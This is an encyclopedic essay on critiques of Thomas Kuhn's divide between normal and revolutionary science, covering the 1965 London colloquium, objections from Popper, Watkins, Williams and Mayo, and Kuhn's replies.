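# Critiques of the sharp divide between normal and revolutionary science

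## Kuhn's two kinds of science

Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science from revolutionary science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Normal science takes an accepted framework for granted and extends it by solving the puzzles that arise within it. In a revolution, a scientific community replaces some of its basic commitments. Kuhn held that a mature science alternates between long periods of normal work and rare revolutions. Some critics of this division doubt that scientists ever replace a whole framework at once, and others doubt that they ever work within one as obediently as Kuhn described.

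Kuhn argued against the textbook picture of science, in which knowledge grows as each generation adds new facts and laws. Historians who tried to chronicle that growth kept running into questions they couldn't answer well, such as when oxygen was discovered. They also found that discarded theories, studied in their historical context, looked no less scientific than current ones. Kuhn reasoned that if those theories were science, then science has included beliefs that contradict today's, and it cannot have developed by simple addition.

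### The cycle

Kuhn called the framework a *paradigm*. Provisionally, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that a community accepts as the model for its further work, or the shared framework that grows up around such an achievement. Newton's *Principia* is a typical example. A critic later counted twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book. To serve as a paradigm, an achievement must be impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do.

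Kuhn called most of the remaining work "mopping up." Newton's theory implied that a single constant fixes the strength of gravity between bodies everywhere, but for a century after the *Principia* nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Henry Cavendish did so in the 1790s, and physicists went on refining the value long afterwards. In other normal work, researchers compare predictions with observations or extend a theory to cases where its application is still unclear. In nearly all normal work, they have a fair idea of what the answer will look like, and the difficulty is in finding a way to reach it.

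Kuhn called the problems of normal science *puzzles*, as in jigsaw puzzles. The framework defines the problem, and researchers trust it to make the problem solvable, so failure counts against the researcher. Kuhn remarked that a cure for cancer matters far more than most puzzles but may not be one, because it may have no solution. The motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, was a real puzzle. For some sixty years after Newton's first calculation, astronomers could derive only half of the observed motion from his laws. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most did not take the idea seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law could stand and that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it.

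An *anomaly* is a result that violates what the paradigm led researchers to expect. Every paradigm has some, and scientists can usually put them aside without harm. Occasionally the best people in the field fail to resolve one for so long, or it concerns something so basic, that they stop treating it as one more puzzle. The field is then in *crisis*, and its members turn to what Kuhn called *extraordinary science*, research done while the framework itself is in question. They propose many versions of the theory, try almost anything, complain openly and argue about philosophy. If the community adopts a rival framework, a revolution has occurred and normal science resumes under the new paradigm. Kuhn insisted that scientists give up one paradigm only when they accept another.

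Eighteenth-century chemistry went through the whole cycle. Chemists believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, and they planned and interpreted their experiments accordingly. In 1756 Joseph Black showed that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differs consistently from ordinary air, and other chemists soon isolated more gases, which were hard to explain with the theory. As chemists used the balance more, they also found more substances that gained weight when roasted, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. By the early 1770s, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. From 1777 Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning bodies take up a gas from the air, oxygen, and his textbook defined the field's problems and methods for the next generation.

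Joseph Priestley had collected the same gas in 1774, but he never accepted Lavoisier's account of it. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning ordinary air with less than its usual phlogiston. A chemist who denies that phlogiston exists cannot use that term, and Priestley's vocabulary had no equivalent for Lavoisier's term. This is *incommensurability*, the lack of a common vocabulary into which both theories can be translated without loss. In 1962 Kuhn used the word more loosely, for differences in how scientists see the world and practise science. He concluded from such differences that each side in a revolution defends its paradigm with arguments that presuppose it, so the arguments can persuade opponents but cannot compel them to agree.

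### The London colloquium

Much of the criticism of this scheme goes back to a symposium at Bedford College, London, on 13 July 1965. The symposium was part of a week-long congress in the philosophy of science, whose proceedings also include volumes on mathematics and inductive logic, though Wray (2021), in *Interpreting Kuhn*, describes the whole event as dedicated to Kuhn's book. The Kuhn symposium produced the fourth volume of the proceedings, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970).

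Karl Popper took the chair. He was the leading advocate of the view that science advances by criticism. On this view, scientists should propose bold theories and then do their best to refute them, and a theory that no observation could refute is not scientific. Imre Lakatos, the colloquium's secretary, and Paul Feyerabend, Kuhn's former colleague at Berkeley, were to have been the other main speakers, but Feyerabend could not come and Lakatos was too busy running the event. John Watkins of the London School of Economics replied to Kuhn instead, with a few weeks' notice. Kuhn had not expected anyone to need his text before the day, so he rushed it across the Atlantic in pieces as he typed it. Watkins admitted that the haste had aggravated his tendency to disregard qualifications.

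The papers in the 1970 volume were completed at different times, so the book is not a transcript. Kuhn's opening paper appears essentially as he read it, and Watkins, Popper, Stephen Toulmin and L. Pearce Williams slightly amended their talks. Margaret Masterman finished her paper in 1966, and the contributions of Lakatos and Feyerabend, like Kuhn's closing reply, date from 1969. This matters to anyone reading the book as a debate, because some contributors had four years to prepare while Watkins had a few weeks.

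Kuhn's opening paper compared his view with Popper's. He thought they agreed on most points, including that science does not grow by accumulation and that observation is entangled with theory. They disagreed about what scientists test. A chemist may guess that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth, or a physiologist that one ingredient in the diet is making the rats fat. Kuhn argued that scientists test guesses like these all the time, but in normal science they take current theory as given, so a failed guess reflects on the scientist who made it and not on the theory. Popper's favourite examples, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition that checked Einstein's general relativity, did test theories, but they were very rare. Kuhn accused Popper of describing all of science in terms that fit only its occasional revolutions.

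The test case was astrology, which Popper had excluded from science, arguing that astrologers kept their forecasts too vague to refute. Kuhn replied that many recorded forecasts had plainly failed and that astrologers knew it, but had no way to turn a failure into research. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could measure again or adjust the model, whereas astrologers faced so many possible sources of error, most of them beyond anyone's control, that they could learn nothing from a particular failure.

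From this Kuhn drew a conclusion that reversed Popper's view. He held that philosophers argue endlessly about fundamentals, while a field becomes a science when its members stop doing so and resume only in a crisis. He wrote that it is "the abandonment of critical discourse that marks the transition to a science". Watkins singled out that sentence as a summary of the main conflict. Kuhn had qualified it with "in a sense", though, and shortly before it he had warned against looking for a sharp criterion of what counts as science.

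### Five things a sharp divide can mean

Philosophers still disagree about whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has taken place. They also disagree about what one would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes. This is partly because discussions of a sharp divide conflate five claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The *kind claim* is that normal and revolutionary change differ in kind, not only in degree. An unbroken series of historical episodes, each discarding slightly more of the old framework than the last, would refute it. Kuhn's London paper applied the same principle to birds. People can tell swans from geese without a definition, he argued, because no creatures lie between them. If someone found animals that bridged the gap by barely perceptible steps, the boundary would become arbitrary.

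In 1962, Kuhn clearly claimed that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind. He called normal science "highly cumulative" and defined revolutions as non-cumulative episodes. But he also counted very small upheavals as revolutions, including the discovery of a new phenomenon that disturbs a single specialty, and he placed discoveries on a continuum from the shocking to the anticipated. This makes the claim harder to defend, because even the smallest revolution must then differ in kind from normal science.

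The *succession claim* holds that normal and revolutionary science occupy different periods. It would be false for a field whose members solved routine puzzles and replaced their foundations during the same decades. Kuhn also made this claim, as a description of the usual pattern of a mature science, and wrote that debates over fundamentals almost disappear in normal periods. However, these periods apply to individual specialties rather than to science as a whole. After Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists who worked with cathode rays had to change their procedures and repeat finished experiments, while astronomers could simply add a new type of radiation to the list. A revolution also has no exact date. In the introduction to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that a community never assimilates a new theory overnight.

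The *monopoly claim* is that a single paradigm at a time governs a field and its members' thinking. A mature field in which two rival frameworks flourished side by side for decades would be a counterexample. Kuhn held something close to this claim, writing that scientific training gives the accepted answers "a deep hold on the scientific mind" and that to desert the paradigm is to stop practising the science it defines. But he conceded in his preface that two paradigms can coexist peacefully in a mature science, though rarely. Watkins described Kuhn's scientific community as "an essentially closed society", shaken now and then by collective nervous breakdowns. The version of the claim that allows no exceptions seems to owe more to Watkins than to Kuhn.

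The *wholesale claim* is that theory, methods, standards and observation all change together in a revolution. A revolution that changed a field's theory but left its instruments and measurements as they were would refute it. Kuhn's 1962 text can be read as making this claim or a more modest one. Kuhn wrote that the revolutions of Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein each replaced a theory, shifted the field's problems and standards, and transformed the scientific imagination, and he called such changes the defining characteristics of revolutions. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* he added that the world a scientist inhabits depends jointly on the environment and on the tradition in which the scientist trained. But his formal definition says only that a revolution replaces a paradigm "in whole or in part", and some of his smaller examples are also modest. X-rays,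 for instance, upset laboratory practice but contradicted no established theory. Readers who took every revolution to be total could quote passages in support, but they had to overlook the definition.

The *advance-recognition claim* is that people can tell beforehand whether a piece of work is normal or revolutionary. Anyone who wanted to fund or permit only one kind would need it to be true. A project that everyone involved considered routine but that overturned the framework would refute it. Of the five claims, it is the least likely to be Kuhn's, because his own book is full of such projects. Roentgen was doing an ordinary study of cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. James Clerk Maxwell believed that his electromagnetic theory was compatible with a Newtonian account of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, but the theory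 eventually threw Newtonian physics into crisis.

Kuhn offered a set of symptoms, such as multiplying versions of a theory and open discontent, that mark a field as being in crisis whether or not a revolution follows. These symptoms describe the condition of a field, which is not enough to make a forecast about a particular experiment. Watkins doubted that anyone can recognise even the failure of a paradigm at the time. He objected that, since Kuhn granted that every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, nobody can say how many are too many until scientists have already moved to a new paradigm.

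## Popper on the gradations between routine and revolutionary work

Karl Popper accepted a good deal of Kuhn's criticism. In *Normal Science and its Dangers* (1970), his contribution to the London symposium, he called it the most interesting criticism of his views he had met. He agreed that normal science exists and that historians must take account of it, and he admitted that he had been "only dimly aware" of how it differs from extraordinary science. But he pointed out that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* had opened in 1934 with the similar thought that a scientist, unlike a philosopher, can go straight to a problem because a structure of accepted doctrine already exists.

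Popper then objected, on factual grounds, that many gradations lie between Kuhn's normal scientist and his extraordinary one, and that few scientists known to history were normal in Kuhn's sense. He also made the evaluative objection that the normal scientist has been badly educated and is a danger to science. The two objections need to be treated separately, because disliking normal science is no evidence that it is rare. Popper himself mixed them when he remarked that, on Kuhn's view, many great scientists must have been normal, and that since he didn't feel sorry for them, Kuhn couldn't be quite right.

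That inference works only if normal scientists are as pitiable as Popper described them. Kuhn defined normal science by what researchers take for granted while they work, whereas Popper described a type of person, the "not-too-critical professional", who accepts the ruling dogma and adopts a new theory only once almost everybody else is ready to. Cavendish was doing normal science in Kuhn's sense when he measured the strength of gravity, but that doesn't mean he was the type of person Popper described.

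### Scientists in between

Popper's main example of an intermediate figure was Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who explained heat by the motion of atoms. Boltzmann largely followed Maxwell and started no major revolution, but he opposed the ruling fashion in continental physics. Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before *The Origin of Species*, but his account of the voyage of the Beagle is full of new and fundamental problems, with competing guesses at their solutions. Even descriptive botany, which Popper thought about as unrevolutionary as a science can be, raises questions about where plants grow, which diseases attack them and why some strains resist. Botanists need experiments to answer many of these questions, which leads them almost imperceptibly into plant physiology.

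Popper's gradations are among people and problems, whereas the kind claim is about changes in what a community believes. A botanist can go from mapping species to experimenting on them without giving up any basic commitment, so the whole series may be normal science. To damage the kind claim, Popper needed a series of changes that each discarded slightly more of the framework than the last, and he didn't give one. His examples are evidence against sorting scientists into two types. Darwin's is also weak evidence against the succession claim, since he was already working on fundamental problems when no revolution was under way.

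Popper's remark about scientists known to history is weaker evidence, because historians mostly record innovators, while Kuhn was describing the bulk of research.

A single project can also begin as normal science and become revolutionary. LaLumia, in *Kuhn and His Critics on Normal and Revolutionary Science*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who began by assuming, like all earlier astronomers, that heavenly motions are circular. Kepler insisted on a precise fit to Tycho Brahe's observations, an ordinary aim in normal science, and this forced him to replace the circle with the ellipse. LaLumia concludes that extraordinary science is a part of normal science that people mostly recognise in hindsight. The case is good evidence against the claim that revolutionary work can be recognised in advance. It is weaker evidence against the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind,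 because the ellipse still replaced something that astronomers had treated as basic.

### The charge of bad teaching

Popper thought that the normal scientist had learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it, and he considered this especially common in quantum mechanics. It reminded him of a conversation in about 1933 with the physicist Philipp Frank, who complained that most of his engineering students wanted only accepted facts that they could apply with a good conscience. Popper feared that this attitude might become normal in science too, which he called a danger to civilisation.

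Schindler, in *Normal Science*, replies that scientists have good reasons to keep a paradigm. It has solved problems that its rivals could not, and critics have no case for abandoning it as long as it continues to do so and nothing better is available. Its users also notice its faults. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and they searched hard for an explanation. Schindler finds the dogmatism in Kuhn's account of how students learn, and notes that *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* never calls normal research dogmatic.

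Kuhn had given Popper some cause, however. In 1961 he presented a paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", which he later refused to let anyone reprint. He also agreed to come to London only if the organisers dropped "Dogma and Revolution" from the title of his session. Schindler's defence does not remove the worry about teaching, and Wray (2024) argues in *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* that teachers could reduce the dogmatism in scientific education.

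Popper wanted some dogmatism. He held that scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Parusniková objects that he had no objective criterion for how much dogmatism is right, and that without one his demand for criticism loses its force. Kuhn had no such criterion either, but he did not think scientists need one. He argued that they should differ in how much failure they tolerate, so that some defend the old theory while others risk looking for a new one. By 1969 he thought he and Popper differed only in nuance here, with Popper putting more weight on the deliberate search for weak points. None of this counts against any of the five claims. Fearing the spread of normal science makes sense only if people can distinguish it from something else.

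### Rival theories of matter

Popper made a more damaging factual objection to Kuhn's sequence of ruling theories and revolutions. He thought it fitted astronomy fairly well, but not biology since Darwin and Pasteur, and not the theory of matter. At least three kinds of theory of matter had competed since antiquity. One held that matter is continuous, another that it consists of atoms, and a third tried to combine the two. For a time they also competed with Ernst Mach's view that matter is a metaphysical idea and that physics could have no theory of its structure. According to Popper, the rivals had argued constantly and fruitfully. If he was right, the monopoly claim is false of one of the oldest subjects in science, and the succession claim is doubtful too, since the debate over fundamentals never stopped.

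Watkins used the same example. In his closing essay for Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn accepted the history but denied that theories of matter had been the subject of any one field. Until about 1940, he wrote, the phrase "theories of matter" did not even separate science from philosophy, let alone identify a community of experts. Scientists used such theories as tools, and different specialties chose different ones. Even members of the same specialty could disagree about them. Through John Dalton's atomic theory, chemists in the early nineteenth century came to share laws about the proportions in which elements combine, but they disagreed about whether atoms exist.

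The history of atomism supports part of this reply. Chalmers (2009), in *Atomism*, argues that no scientific version of atomism emerged until well into the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes Greek atomism as a metaphysical thesis, whereas present knowledge of atoms rests on specific experiments and quantum mechanics. On this account, most of the long rivalry came before a mature science of matter, and Kuhn claimed a monopoly only for mature sciences.

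The nineteenth century is harder for Kuhn to explain. Popper noted that the fashion Boltzmann resisted was dominant on the Continent but had few followers in England, and Feyerabend also pointed to rival approaches in the physics of the period. Kuhn could answer that these physicists belonged to different communities, each with its own paradigm. However, he identified communities partly by the relative unanimity of their members' judgement. If physicists count as separate communities because they disagree, no rivalry could refute the monopoly claim. The claim remains testable only if historians identify communities by his other criteria, such as shared training and close communication.

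Kuhn also had to concede a lot when he cited the chemists. Schindler, summarising the usual account, lists metaphysical views among the contents of a paradigm. But chemists who disagreed about whether atoms exist did not share a view of what matter is. Kuhn's reply therefore supports, at most, a monopoly over laws and working methods, not over what scientists believe.

### The myth of the framework

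Popper thought Kuhn's whole theory depended on a logical mistake, which he called the "myth of the framework". This is the view that people can argue rationally only if they already agree on a common language and basic assumptions. If it were true, scientists could criticise one another's solutions to puzzles but could never rationally discuss the framework itself.

Popper granted that such discussions are difficult, but thought Kuhn had exaggerated the difficulty into an impossibility. People translate between languages as different as English and Hopi. Physicists can compare Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, and can use Einstein's to show that Newton's is an excellent approximation, except for planets or comets on markedly elongated orbits. Popper concluded that people are prisoners of their framework only in a "Pickwickian" sense, meaning not really. He thought that they could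 break out at any time if they tried, and that they would then be in another framework, but a better and roomier one.

Kuhn replied that learning a second language is much easier than translating well, because even a fluent bilingual has to sacrifice some of the meaning. He also thought Popper had contradicted himself. Popper agreed that scientists need a framework, but Kuhn wrote that nothing can easily be "simultaneously essential and freely dispensible".

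This retort fails logically, because scientists may need some framework without needing the one they have. Popper had said explicitly that anyone who leaves one framework enters another.

Kuhn's better argument in the same essay is that scientists have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. The history of quantum theory supports this. From 1900 physicists increasingly recognised that Max Planck's quantum hypothesis was inconsistent with the rest of physics, but after 1911 most of them stopped trying to remove the inconsistency. Kuhn wrote that for more than a decade Einstein was the only physicist of note who kept looking for a consistent theory. Others worked on technical puzzles about atoms and their spectra, and by 1922 this work had isolated three problems that existing methods seemed unable to solve. Two of them helped lead to the first version of quantum mechanics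 about three years later. Einstein had wanted to break out of the old framework all along, so Popper's claim that scientists can do so "at any time" is too strong.

The same episode favours Popper on another point. Physicists openly acknowledged that the framework guiding their work was inconsistent, and they made discoveries with it anyway. This weakens the monopoly claim as it applies to scientists' thinking. It does not affect the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind, because Popper also believed that revolutions replace frameworks. Kuhn pointed out that if they do, scientists must do some other kind of work between revolutions, which he called normal science.

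### Faraday's diary

The historian L. Pearce Williams doubted that either Popper or Kuhn had the evidence to say what most scientists do. In his short paper for the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he took Michael Faraday's electrical research of the 1830s as an example. Judging by the published papers, this work was an ideal example of normal science. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, apparently by accident, and each new step seemed to follow clearly from the previous one. Early writers on Faraday portrayed him as a master experimentalist who never had a theoretical idea. But his diary, notes and letters show that from 1821 he was testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force. Williams asked how many other scientists who look normal in print were "really revolutionaries at heart".

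Williams did not think this settled matters in Popper's favour. Between 1870 and 1900, spectroscopists mapped the light given off by the elements with increasing precision and refuted very little, yet it would be absurd to deny that they were scientists. He concluded that the history of science could not yet support either philosophy. Kuhn agreed that historians needed to do far more research but disagreed with Williams's conclusions.

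LaLumia, by contrast, lists Faraday among the scientists who were not revolutionary. He judges by the consequences of the research for the dominant theory, while Williams judges by what Faraday was trying to find out. Kuhn's definition depends on whether a community gave up basic commitments, which a private diary can't show. The Faraday case therefore doesn't refute the kind claim. It does count against the monopoly claim, since Faraday was questioning fundamentals all the while, even though his papers look like puzzle-solving. It also counts against the advance-recognition claim, because anyone who had classified his research by reading those papers would have misjudged what he was doing.

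### Normal science as severe testing

Popper assumed that work inside a framework is uncritical. Mayo (1996), in *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science*, argues that such work contains the most effective criticism in science. She takes Kuhn's remark that a failed puzzle solution counts against the researcher to mean only that the researcher's hypothesis has failed a test. The hypothesis is modest, such as that a particular ingredient is making rats fat, but researchers can test it severely.

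A test is severe, in Mayo's sense, if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. Suppose that researchers remove the suspect ingredient and the rats grow thinner. This is a poor test if the new diet also contains less food, because the rats would probably have lost weight even if the ingredient had no effect. If the researchers keep the amount of food and everything else the same, a false hypothesis would probably fail, so passing counts as evidence. By the same standard, researchers may not rescue a failed solution by changing the problem or blaming the background theory without good evidence. On this reading, a science that matures stops attacking its fundamentals because of failures that nobody can trace to a cause.

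Mayo then uses this account of normal science to criticize Kuhn's account of revolutions. She separates two things he had combined in a paradigm, a source of problems and the tools for testing proposed solutions. The tools come from mathematics, statistics, theories of instruments and elsewhere, and supporters of rival theories can share them. Kuhn held that each side's arguments presuppose its own paradigm. Mayo replies that a field in crisis has established by its own tests that certain anomalies are real. When a rival theory appears, the field's members can't dismiss those anomalies without breaking the rules that made their work scientific.

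This is a strong objection to the wholesale claim because it gives a reason to expect some standards of testing to survive a revolution. It explains less well how scientists choose the new theory. Mayo argues only that Kuhn was wrong to rule out experiments guiding the choice, not that they always do. In his 1969 reply, Kuhn said that scientists share good reasons for preferring one theory to another, such as accuracy and simplicity, but apply them differently. Even when scientists agree on a measurement, it can leave the choice open. The chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight, for example, accepted what the balance showed and kept the theory.

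## Watkins on how a revolution could start

Scientists can choose a new theory only if somebody has already invented it. John Watkins argued that nobody could invent one in normal science as Kuhn described it. In *Against 'Normal Science'* (1970), his paper for the London symposium, he focused on the first scientist to take up a new paradigm. Later converts can learn it from colleagues, but the first has to invent it while supposedly still thinking entirely in terms of the old one.

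Watkins took three theses from Kuhn and derived two more from them:

1. *Paradigm monopoly.* A scientist under the sway of one paradigm cannot seriously entertain a rival.
2. *No interregnum.* A scientist spends little or no time without a paradigm and abandons one only to embrace another.
3. *Incompatibility.* A new paradigm contradicts the one it replaces.
4. *Gestalt switch.* It follows from the first three theses that a scientist changes paradigms quickly and all at once, much as someone looking at an ambiguous drawing of a bird suddenly sees an antelope.
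5. *Instant paradigm.* Before the switch, the inventor could not think along the new lines at all. Inventing the paradigm and switching to it must therefore be the same event, so the invention is sudden too.

Watkins admitted to some malice in the name "instant paradigm". Instant coffee, he explained, is made all at once, unlike a steak-and-kidney pie. He did not believe that even a genius could in one night devise a theory strong enough to displace a well-developed and unrefuted one. If an instant paradigm is impossible, at least one of the first three theses is false. Watkins kept incompatibility, which fit Popper's demand that a new theory make predictions that conflict with the old one's, and rejected the other two. He argued that a serious rival takes years to develop, so somebody must have been thinking heretically all that time, and the scientific community cannot be a closed society.

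Kuhn had said something very close to the conclusion that Watkins found incredible. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm, or enough of a hint to develop into one later, comes to its inventor all at once, sometimes at night. In London he said that theories are invented "in one piece".

### Considering a theory and accepting it

The step from the gestalt switch to the instant paradigm depends on how strong the monopoly is. If it only prevents scientists from accepting two incompatible paradigms at once, a scientist could spend ten years working out a rival without believing it, then be converted in an afternoon. Watkins's conclusion that the new paradigm must also be invented suddenly follows only if scientists cannot even consider a rival, which is how he stated the monopoly thesis.

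Kuhn described scientists in a crisis as constantly generating speculative theories, which they can give up fairly easily if the theories fail. Watkins's argument leaves out the crisis stage, which Kuhn had put between normal science and revolution to explain how a new paradigm becomes possible.

However, Kuhn granted that a new paradigm often appears before a crisis has developed far, so the crisis does not always come early enough to help. Lavoisier left a sealed note on his ideas at the French Academy within a year of the first careful work on the weight problem that troubled phlogiston chemists. Thomas Young first described his wave theory of light when the crisis in optics was barely noticeable. Kuhn supposed that whatever happened between the first sign of trouble and the new idea was largely unconscious, and he called the final stage of invention inscrutable. He also observed that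 the inventors are almost always young or new to the field, and so less committed to its rules. If he was right, the paradigm's monopoly is weakest over the people who start revolutions, but he admitted that the evidence for his observation needed systematic study.

The no-interregnum thesis also has a weaker reading, in which scientists can lose confidence in a paradigm long before they have another, though Kuhn held that they do not renounce it until then. A few months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Pauli had not left physics or found a replacement for the old theory, but he was floundering, which Watkins thought Kuhn had ruled out.

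Watkins doubted Kuhn's claim that successive paradigms can be both incompatible and, as Kuhn thought they often were, incommensurable. Someone who thinks that Genesis and geology belong to different universes of discourse usually concludes that they do not contradict each other. The objection is fair if incommensurable theories have nothing in common, but Kuhn claimed only that communication between the two sides is partial. Astronomers who disagree about what a planet is can still make incompatible predictions about the position of Mars.

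Watkins also assumed that a new paradigm must be impressive from the beginning, since it has to turn its inventor against the old one. Kuhn thought that most new paradigms start out crude. Lavoisier at first took oxygen to be "the air itself entire", and his theory could not account for the many new gases that chemists were finding. Copernicus's system hardly improved on Ptolemy's predictions until Kepler revised it. Some people adopt such a theory for aesthetic or personal reasons. Kepler did so partly because he revered the sun. If a promising hint can convert someone, it is much more plausible that a paradigm could be invented suddenly.

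Watkins turned to Pierre Duhem for historical evidence. Duhem, a French physicist who also traced modern mechanics back to the Middle Ages, had asked whether any mind is powerful enough to create a physical theory in one piece, and answered "Surely no". His example was the inverse-square law, central to Newton's theory, by which the attraction between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. He followed its development back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle's idea that heavy bodies seek the centre of the earth.

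This history shows that Newton did not invent all the parts of his theory, but not how quickly he put them together. A law of attraction without laws of motion was not yet a rival system of physics. The example therefore refutes the claim that theories are invented in one piece only if inventing the parts counts as part of inventing the theory. It is better evidence that unorthodox ideas can circulate for a long time before anyone makes a revolution out of them. Kuhn gave examples of this from the seventeenth century, when Jean Rey, Hooke and John Mayow all suggested that burning bodies absorb something from the air. Few people listened, because the idea didn't address any problem that worried chemists.

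### A monopoly over whom?

Rey, Hooke and Mayow could think of an alternative even though their colleagues ignored it. This contradicts Kuhn only if he meant that a paradigm dominates each scientist, not just the community.

Watkins had good reasons for taking Kuhn to mean each scientist. Kuhn had called a change of paradigm a "conversion experience" and had written that someone who rejects a paradigm without a substitute rejects science itself. Struck by this religious language, Watkins compared the normal scientist to a theologian who finds two biblical passages that seem to conflict. Doctrine guarantees that a reconciliation exists, so the theologian only has to find it. Watkins suspected that Kuhn admired normal science because he thought of science as the scientist's religion. Kuhn answered that it was no problem if his description of mature science also fitted theology and bank robbery.

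In his closing reply, Kuhn said that the unit of his explanations was the group. Its members share values and training but apply them differently, depending on their personalities and earlier research. He thought this variation was useful because a group spreads its risk when its members make different choices. He imagined, as a deliberately absurd example, calculating the probability that each of two theories would succeed and assigning a matching fraction of the profession to work on it.

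The 1962 book already contained much of this view. Kuhn wrote there that the members of a community shift their allegiances until only a few holdouts remain, rather than converting as a single group. He also wrote that a community can change paradigms within a generation even if many of its members never do. Wray (2006), in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, explicitly distinguishes a change in an individual's views from a revolution in a community. When Tycho Brahe adopted a new theory of the planets, he changed his mind, but astronomy did not undergo a revolution. Wray adds that Kuhn later admitted confusing the two levels when he wrote as if a whole community could experience a gestalt switch.

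Watkins's derivation fails on the community reading. Even if a specialty trains its students in one paradigm and nearly all its members use it, one of them may have spent years developing a rival, so the rival need not appear overnight. But accepting this reading also means conceding what Watkins most wanted to establish, that the ruling paradigm does not prevent every scientist from criticising it or playing with alternatives. Most scientists have no good reason to do so while the theory succeeds, but, as Schindler points out, they are still able to. The monopoly claim then holds only for what a field teaches and uses.

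The community reading also blurs the boundary between periods. Kuhn estimated that a typical modern specialty has about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. If allegiances shift one at a time, then for some years thirty members may work on the new theory while the other seventy keep solving puzzles with the old one. The two theories may still differ in kind, but the specialty would include normal and revolutionary work at the same time.

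### From Kepler's laws to Newton's theory

Watkins thought he had a case in which no crisis had prepared the way at all. Before Newton, he said, Kepler's laws were the dominant theory of the solar system. According to Kepler, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the cube of its average distance from the sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. Newton's theory contradicts both laws, as Duhem had pointed out. The planets attract one another, so none of them follows an exact ellipse. For a planet of mass *m* circling a sun of mass *M*, with average distance *a* and period *T*, Newton's theory gives, if the other planets are ignored,

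*a*³/*T*² = *G*(*M* + *m*)/4π²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The ratio is therefore slightly larger for a heavier planet. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, the difference is about a tenth of one per cent.

Astronomers did know of one discrepancy. Newton reported that Jupiter disturbed Saturn's orbit enough to puzzle astronomers whenever the two planets came into conjunction. But every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, and Watkins found no sign that anyone thought Kepler's system had failed. Newton attached his remark about Saturn to a proposition that stated Kepler's first two laws without correcting them, and Edmond Halley said in his review of the *Principia* that Newton had demonstrated Kepler's hypothesis. Watkins concluded that a dominant theory can give way because someone has freely worked out a better one, and that a crisis may have theoretical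 rather than empirical causes.

Kuhn gave two answers. He first doubted that the change was a revolution for astronomers, though he said he lacked the evidence to be certain. Most of them already explained the planets' paths by mechanical causes and did not care about the geometrical perfection of the ellipse, so a small adjustment to the mechanism could account for departures from it. He then argued that Newton's corrections were a by-product of his work in mechanics, which had been in a widely recognised crisis since the acceptance of Copernicus. Once astronomers accepted that the earth moved, the old explanation of why heavy bodies fall no longer worked, and Copernicus had not supplied another.

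The reply about mechanics is convincing for Newton's own work but less helpful to Kuhn's general scheme. Kuhn had written that in his typical cases the breakdown came no more than a decade or two before the new theory, and that Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death in 1543. Even if the crisis in mechanics began only at the end of that period, it lasted more than forty years before the *Principia* appeared in 1687. Such a long gap between paradigms fits Watkins's picture of prolonged free thinking at least as well as Kuhn's picture of a short upheaval.

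Kuhn's reply also suggests that revolutions are hard to predict. An astronomer looking for signs of crisis in 1680 would have found a successful theory with a puzzle about Saturn. The theory that replaced it came from a neighbouring field. If the result was a revolution for astronomers, it happened without a crisis in astronomy. If it was not, then a new theory can contradict a field's established laws without causing a revolution there, and historians have to find out which of the old commitments were basic. Kuhn thought they often need to know how scientists received the change, which they can learn only afterwards.

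Kuhn agreed with Watkins that his own book's account of what causes crises had given too small a role to puzzles about conflicts between theories, or between different uses of the same theory.

### How many anomalies are too many

Kuhn held that scientists replace a theory when it has "ceased adequately to support a puzzle-solving tradition". Watkins called this criterion vague, because nobody knows how much anomaly is intolerable until scientists have already changed paradigms. He contrasted this with Popper's idea of testability, which he thought relatively sharp.

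Two anomalies in Newtonian physics illustrate the problem. The theory gave the wrong speed for sound and the wrong motion for Mercury. Kuhn observed that physicists knew about both for a long time without seriously questioning Newton. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, unexpectedly explained the speed of sound, so patience was justified. Mercury's motion was explained only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, after a crisis that this anomaly had not caused. Physicists could not have known which anomaly would require a new theory by counting discrepancies or noting how long they had lasted.

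Kuhn thought there was probably no general rule for what makes an anomaly pressing, but he listed some possible reasons. The anomaly may contradict a fundamental principle, obstruct a practical application such as the calendar, or look worse once better techniques are available.

In his reply, Kuhn accepted the charge of vagueness but said it applied to Popper too. Testability is precise when it means only that some possible observation would contradict a theory, and Kuhn also relied on it. But scientists have to decide whether an actual bad result refutes the theory or merely shows that somebody made a mistake, and Popper had no precise rule for that decision either. This answers Watkins's comparison well because it shows that both philosophers faced the same difficulty, though it does not resolve it.

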